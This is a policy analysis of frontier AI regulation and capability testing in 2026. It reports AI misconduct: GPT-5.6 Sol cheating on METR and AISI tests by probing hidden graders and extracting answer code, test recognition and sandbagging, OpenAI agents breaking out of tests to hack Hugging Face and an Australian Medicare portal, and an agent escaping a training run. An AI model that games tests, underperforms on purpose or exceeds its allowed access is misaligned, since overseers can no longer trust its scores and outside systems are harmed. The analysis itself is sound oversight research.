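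The legal texts cover harm that occurs without a human wrongdoer. All three state laws define catastrophic risk to include a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU's definition of systemic risk does not require a human wrongdoer either.

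The totals treat all eight policies as equally valuable, so an assumption with a low total can still be important. Export controls are the only policy in the table designed for foreign developers who will not cooperate. If control of the chip supply failed, only export controls would lose most of their effect, but nothing else in force could easily replace them.

### Do the state laws need slow spread?

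The hardest cell to code is the "partly" for slow spread in the row for the state laws.

The case for "yes" is that the laws have compute and revenue thresholds, so a smaller company with a model close to last year's frontier may not have to publish anything. California's legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further legislation may then be needed. If dangerous capabilities reached such companies within months, the laws would soon cover only some of the companies that had them. Developers are encouraged but not required to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

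The California and New York laws arguably don't depend on capabilities spreading slowly. Both legislatures said they intended to create more transparency, and a public account of what the newest models can do becomes more valuable if capabilities spread quickly, because it describes what many other people will soon have. A bank or a hospital could use it to prepare. Some of the risk is also unrelated to spread. A frontier developer that lost control of its own model, with deadly results, would have to report it whether or not anyone else had a similar one.

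The disagreement is mostly about what counts as the law's effect. If the effect is fewer catastrophes, "yes" is a fair answer. If it is better information, the information is still useful when spread is fast, but people have less time to act on it and more incidents happen outside the law's reach. "Partly" seems right on balance, because these laws mainly produce information.

New York's law would have been easier to code for its assumptions in its original form. The version that first passed prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also defined knowledge distillation, one way that capabilities spread, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Governor Kathy Hochul objected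 that the bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough. The amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amended text contains neither the prohibition nor the definition.

A ban on deployment prevents misuse only while nobody else offers the same capability, so the original law would clearly have been a "yes" for slow spread. The amended law depends less on slow spread, but it also does less to prevent harm directly. Changing the cell to "yes" would raise the column's total from two to three, still below the totals for cooperation, capable governments, tests and a visible frontier.

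## Tests that reveal dangerous capabilities in time

Under policies based on testing, a developer may release a model or give it fewer safeguards if it scores below a set threshold on tests for a dangerous ability. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three related models. OpenAI treated all three as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but judged that none reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so they did not trigger that part of its framework.

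This inference works only if the score reflects the most the model can do, on a test hard enough to measure it. The model must behave in the test as it would elsewhere, and the test must resemble the harm people fear. The result must also arrive while someone can still act on it.

A low score shows only that the model failed under one set of conditions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. In one of its examples, researchers discovered only after a system's release that it gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code.

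Chance alone can also produce a low score. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack in 5 percent of runs, and each run is independent. A ten-run test would record no successes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. An attacker who ran the same model 100 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.994, if nobody noticed the failures.

### Drawing out the full ability

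Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. A model's test score depends partly on the instructions, tools and computing budget it is given. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, that models that fail without tools often succeed with a better set-up.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits its standard set of cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens per task, where a token is a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. The limit makes results comparable from year to year, but they understate what the models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

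A developer can also improve a model without changing its name. In AISI's tests on a simulated network attack, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. Users keep finding better tools and instructions after a release, so a test on release day can measure only the capabilities testers have managed to elicit by then.

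### Tests that become too easy

A test also stops being useful when models solve nearly everything in it, because the score no longer shows how far their abilities exceed the test. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has this problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

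In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three OpenAI models, and got three very different estimates of its capabilities, depending on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

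| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may hide a real ability, since the model might have solved the task without cheating. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

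METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach "Critical", the level above High, for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test did not establish it, and some of the evidence came from the model's developer.

The problem extends across models and testers. AISI found cheating in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of cyber test runs across five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards helped little, because they described their actions as wrong in fewer than half of cases. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the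 capabilities METR tracks are "getting harder to measure".

### A network attack that separated the models

Some tests distinguish clearly between models. AISI built a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Counting steps also let AISI measure the progress of models that never finished.

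The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It also predicted that networks without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The test clearly separated the older model from the newer ones, but it went from impossible to routine within a few months. With success already at 100 percent, the success rate can't show whether the next model is more capable. On this test, the two Astra models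 differ only in speed and cost. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI's record is good evidence that informative tests are possible. It also suggests that each test stays informative for only months, so the assumption holds only while skilled testers keep replacing them.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test. It might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

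In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked it up to five questions about where each record came from. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would pick out the test about 89 percent of the time and the weakest models about 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

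Some models also say, without being asked, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said so 20 percent of the time at one point in its training and 80 percent of the time later. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises a similar result from 2025, when Apollo Research and OpenAI found a large rise in such statements during an experimental training run that aimed only to improve capabilities.

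Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found little difference between open-weight models' answers with and without statements of recognition in their written reasoning. But Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that recognition made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety test, and the Apollo and OpenAI researchers found that it reduced covert misbehaviour. Recognition may also influence a model that never states it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Deckenbach et al., 2026) found that models that learned about safety tests in training may behave more safely even if they never mention being in one.

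Most of this evidence is about how a model tends to behave, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, but dangerous-capability tests measure what it can do. The main threat to them is therefore sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments, but there is much more evidence that poor elicitation and easy tests distort capability scores. Test recognition is probably a bigger problem for now in tests of whether a model is well behaved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator has already declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

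Good results are also harder to interpret when models can recognise tests. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since those models may have learned to avoid detection.

### From a test score to harm

Leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which suggests that they could help a novice make a virus. The largest study of whether biology tests predict real danger is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet,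 while the other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), so access to AI made no measurable difference to the main result.

However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When they planned it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40.4 percent of the AI group and 18.8 percent of the internet group would succeed. With so few successes in either group, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but anything from 0.74 to 2.62 was plausible.

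The participants' difficulties help explain the gap between test scores and results. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

AISI's own research found more benefit. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. Both findings can be true if AI helps novices with some tasks but not enough for them to complete the whole sequence. In the trial, 68.8 percent of the AI group grew cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical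 significance.

Here the written tests seem to have overstated the danger, but tests can also miss harm. Bengio and colleagues describe models trained to sound warm. These models made errors such as promoting conspiracy theories 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. The trial also does not show that today's models are harmless, because it used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate even for that time.

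### Results that arrive too late

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while the laboratory trial was under way. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. Few developers would delay a release that long, so most rely on faster tests that resemble the harm less closely.

METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten working days before its release in September 2026 and tested it on five tasks. The developer decides how much access outside testers get, and ten days is short for a model that works on a problem for days at a time. Ten consecutive attempts at Zero Energy at GPT-6 Astra's typical pace would take nearly 18 days. Testers can run the attempts in parallel, but then they can't use what they learn from one to improve the next.

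Later tests sometimes reveal capabilities that earlier tests did not. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September 2026, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December, AISI reported that the same model had broken into AISI's hardened network in every completed run.

These results do not necessarily conflict. AISI's network had no human defenders, some of its Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Still, only the more reassuring result had been published in September. By December OpenAI had been selling the model for about three months, though with safeguards that AISI had disabled for its test.

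Even a perfect test before release comes too late for some risks. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies use more capable systems internally than they offer the public. Models can also cause harm during testing, as when OpenAI's models tried to hack the AI company Hugging Face to get the solution to a benchmark.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Developers can avoid some of these problems by adding safeguards whenever they cannot rule out a danger, as several did in 2025 over biological weapons. Weak elicitation and easy tests then do less damage, as long as the developer admits that the result is inconclusive.

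The laboratory trial shows why such a rule is useful. It involved 153 people and lasted eight weeks, yet it could not rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chance of success on a typical task. A developer that insisted on proof would therefore still be waiting for it. The drawback is that precautions may obstruct legitimate biologists for little benefit, which the trial can't rule out either.

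But the rule does not help when a test gives a clear result that is wrong. If a model sandbagged well enough, its developer would believe it had ruled the danger out. A developer that treats every new model as High must also still determine whether the model is Critical, which takes harder tests. Critical was the level at issue when METR could not get a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers also have to test their safeguards. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports that every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, although finding a general bypass took several hours for a newer model and only minutes for an older one. Whether several hours is enough depends on how dangerous the model's capabilities are.

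A developer could avoid most of this by applying its strongest safeguards to every model, regardless of test scores. The safeguards would then not depend on capability tests, but customers would face restrictions on models that didn't need them. Under a voluntary framework, a competitor could refuse to do the same.

### Policies with the same trigger

Suppose a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but its tests wrongly show that it can't. Company frameworks, government testing, vetted access and the EU's duties would all fail, even if everyone followed the rules.

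How often these four policies would fail together depends on why the tests are wrong. Tasks that are too easy mislead only the people who use them, and a second tester with harder tasks may notice. Weak elicitation is more likely to affect several testers at once, because they may have similar tools and budgets. A model that recognised tests and sandbagged could mislead every tester who judged it only by its behaviour. This problem has less evidence behind it than the other two, but if it happened, it would be the most likely to make the four policies fail together.

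Hiring more testers of the same kind would therefore do little about sandbagging, but examining the model's internal activity might do more. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Outside testers can use this method only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

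The state disclosure laws would be weakened less than these four, because people could still report problems they noticed. Chip export controls and compute thresholds would be unaffected, but a regulator would learn from a compute threshold only that the model was large.

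## Cooperation and disclosure by developers

Governments learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. How far they can rely on this information depends on why the company shares it. A company that has only promised to disclose can stop whenever it wants. A legal duty to disclose adds a penalty for withholding information, but the government may be unable to tell whether the company left something out. People outside the company can check a disclosure only if they have the records or access to test it.

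It was largely luck that outsiders could check what happened in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, which had its own records. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July. If the agents had done the same thing inside OpenAI's own network, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

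Most strategies in the portfolio depend on developers to give government testers access, report incidents or assess their own models honestly. They depend on developers most for unreleased models, which outsiders can't buy, test or even count. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

### The pauses of August and September

After the attack, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had also halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent escaped from a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI responded by pausing other training, testing and tool use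 for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The companies announced these pauses themselves, and pausing set them back in a close race. This is evidence that developers will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. But every pause came after an incident, and the company decided what to stop and when to restart. A pause also depends on controls that outsiders can't see. California alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes on 20 September, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

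Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in September to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). These pledges matter more than most because evaluators inside a company could check what it tells the public. How useful they are will depend on who picks the evaluators, what the evaluators may see and whether they can publish without permission.

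The newsletter article *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* is sceptical of the whole response. It argues that the companies whose engineering caused the breach largely wrote the remedies, and that none of the remedies addresses how developers build their test environments. The second point is stronger, though an evaluator with enough access could also inspect a test environment.

### Promises that companies can change

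Version 3.0 of Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had already added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirmed that the risks had changed and publicly announced the adjustment.

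There is a reasonable case for these clauses. A careful company prevents little misuse by withholding a dangerous capability that customers can already get from a careless one, and if it stops development, it may leave the frontier to others. But the argument is much weaker for harm that a company's own model causes without anyone asking it to, because a rival's poor security doesn't make it any safer for OpenAI's agents to escape.

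Anthropic's conduct also shows that the wording of a promise only loosely predicts behaviour. Six months after dropping the pledge, it paused some of its riskier work anyway, though this partial pause of several weeks was much less than the old pledge could have required.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is another promise. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, while the head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page agreement has four layers:

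- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports

The disclosure in the third layer may be harder to check than it sounds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to develop the standards themselves. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

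Courts can sometimes also hold companies to their promises. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, arguing in part that its statements about safety were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit may make companies keep their promises, but it may also make them promise less. The day after it was filed, law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments".

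### The Medicare portal, by date

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Documents the government released in November show who knew what and when. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time.

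| Date | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
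| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

OpenAI apparently took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done. It found the incident in a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A reporting deadline could not have shortened this delay, because such deadlines usually run from discovery, but a duty to monitor models during training and testing might have. In August, OpenAI proposed adding such a duty to California's SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

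OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell the Australian government, a delay that a deadline could have shortened. California's deadline of 15 days from discovery would have meant a report by 27 August, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have meant one by 15 August. But those deadlines apply only to incidents serious enough to meet the legal definition, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The reports also go to state officials, who would have had to pass the warning on to Australia. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, told Altman that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

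The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They rated the impact as "low" and concentrated on fixing the flaw, so the AI Safety Institute heard about it only after a minister's office asked whether anyone had told the institute.

Services Australia could check part of OpenAI's account because the break-in had happened on its own server. It searched its logs for anything the agent had done beyond what the email described. It had no comparable way to check when OpenAI first knew, or how many other organisations the same agent had tried to enter. An official there planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. What a developer tells a government may therefore not reach the public, because officials may have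 their own reasons for keeping an incident quiet.

### SB 53's first year

California's law took effect in January 2026. Shortly before, a Stanford group found that only three of the 13 companies it studied regularly reported incidents, and that companies' transparency scores had fallen on average over the previous year, according to CalMatters (2025).

The Hugging Face attack was the law's first big test. Jonathan Snow, of the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the news site Mission Local. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, for example, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so the attack could arguably still qualify. LawAI, a legal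 research organisation, thinks it "far from clear" whether the breach would trigger reporting under the California, New York or Illinois laws. The public learned about the most prominent AI incident of the year first from its victim, and then from OpenAI's voluntary account and outside investigators.

The law's requirement that companies follow their own frameworks has also led to a dispute. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI rejected this reading but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

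A clearer dispute followed in September. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with SB 53. Under it, the company would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI is "confident" that it complied. It had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that that framework has no category for loss of control. The allegation has not led to a ruling, but it shows the law's main strength, which is that outsiders could notice the missing tiers only because the framework was public.

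The official record of incidents is still limited. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but only from January 2027, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

OpenAI has told investigators more than it has told the public. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out over something every major lab had found. Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena in September,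 but his office says OpenAI still hasn't answered "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and unfair competition, general laws that long predate SB 53.

*Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi and colleagues published in November through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is the most detailed study of SB 53 so far. It calls the law "a critical first step" and is mainly a guide to implementing it. A year after the law passed, the study still treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It recommends that California build its capacity to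 evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Both recommendations concern verification, which is much less developed than the arrangements that rely on trusting developers.

### Has law replaced voluntary commitments?

Supporters of the state laws can fairly claim that the laws turned some promises into obligations. A large developer in California has to follow the framework it publishes. It can still weaken that framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*.

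However, companies still write the content of their frameworks, and an analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for it. This gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because a company that promises four risk ratings can break its promise in four ways.

Verification is weaker still, because SB 53 does not include the third-party audits that were in California's earlier bill, SB-1047. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The disputes of 2026 largely matched this prediction. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments also narrowed which employees the whistleblower protections cover.

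US states have started to create ways to check what AI developers disclose. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other creating a state register of AI auditors. On 18 November he proposed that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). New York has opened a research centre that will evaluate advanced models and help the state review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers (2026). If these plans work, it will be possible to check much more of what developers disclose, but Newsom's proposals are still only recommendations.

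California's frontier AI law doesn't cover developers below its compute threshold. Smaller companies above the threshold must report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but they don't need a safety framework (National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026)).

The legislators behind recent AI safety laws don't seem to think that law has replaced voluntary action. In September, the three who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws jointly asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of AI development, with independent verification. They explained that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They didn't mean the pact to replace legislation.

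### Competition as a common cause

Competition threatens all these forms of cooperation at once because it makes them harder for every developer to sustain. Suppose a rival releases a model as capable as the leading company's, a few weeks earlier and with fewer safeguards. The leading company's framework may let it relax its own safeguards. It has less time to spare for government testers. Vetting customers loses it more revenue, since those it turns away can go to the rival. It also has a reason to promise less the next time it revises the framework that California holds it to.

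The legal duties would survive best because a company can't cancel them. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish something before each release. But the reports would be based on quicker tests and the framework might contain fewer commitments, so the laws would produce less useful information even if every company obeyed them.

Competitor clauses add to the danger by allowing a company to loosen its safeguards once a competitor has done so. That decision can then trigger a third company's clause, so several frameworks that look like separate protections could fail in sequence after a single release.

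Companies can also copy each other's good behaviour. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on outside evaluators, and six companies accepted the White House Accord together. These cases are encouraging, but they are also evidence that the companies' decisions are correlated.

A law that puts the same duty on every competitor can reduce competitive pressure, because no company loses ground by complying. This may be one reason OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* suggests a less flattering reason, that large companies can afford compliance costs that smaller developers of open-weight models can't. Both reasons may apply, but the law relieves pressure only from the competitors it covers, and regulators can't apply it to developers they haven't identified.

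## A frontier that regulators can see

A law can only impose duties on developers that someone has identified. Lawmakers mostly identify developers of frontier models by a number, such as the amount of compute used in training. This approach works only if dangerous models come from a few known firms and training compute or revenue distinguishes those firms and models from others.

These claims can fail separately or together. If OpenAI or Google built a dangerous model with unusually little compute, regulators would know the firm well, but the model could fall outside the law. If a company nobody was watching built such a model, both claims would fail.

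The first claim still looks sound. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and funding to keep building larger and more capable models. The second claim is more doubtful.

### The thresholds in force

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

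California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning in that total. A developer above the threshold is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, and only large developers need a safety framework.

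New York originally used compute to define large developers too, but its 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois uses the same two tests. It requires yearly audits only of large developers, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

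Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the 10²⁶ figure has no strong technical basis. When the Biden administration chose it in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. According to CSIS, by May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI listed three models above it: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between the EU and American thresholds.

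Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had recently withheld from the public as too dangerous, was not among the three. Epoch may have had no estimate for it, because developers often keep their training compute secret. If so, outsiders can't tell whether the state laws cover the model, and a watchdog that suspects a breach can't show that the law applied.

Revenue is easier to check, but it measures sales. *What counts as an AI startup*, by a16z, an investor in AI companies, treats this as an advantage because a company with sales can afford lawyers. It also mentions a company with few employees that reached an annual revenue rate of $500 million in about 15 months. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company growing that fast could sell a frontier model for months before it counted as large.

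### More capability from the same training compute

Better training methods let a developer reach a given capability with less compute. For example, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 performed better on many useful tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of data, then post-train it to improve how it solves problems and responds to users. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, but in 2024 they found ways to make post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a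 rough estimate from limited data.

GPT-4.5 is on the list of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but GPT-5, the stronger model, is not. If the estimates are right, California's threshold would have covered only GPT-4.5 had the law been in force when the two models came out. GPT-5 was not a complete exception. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

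The comparison covers only the final training run. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year. Compute may therefore become a better guide to which models are best again.

A developer can also use more compute when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. GPT-5.5, for example, solved an extra cyber task after the UK's AI Security Institute lifted the token limit. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that existing thresholds ignore this compute. In Ansari's example, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts. These numbers are illustrative, but a real gap of that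 size would put a model below both the American and EU thresholds.

Finally, a developer can train a small model on a larger model's outputs. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the compute used to train the larger model counts towards the smaller one's total.

### How quickly a capability drops below the line

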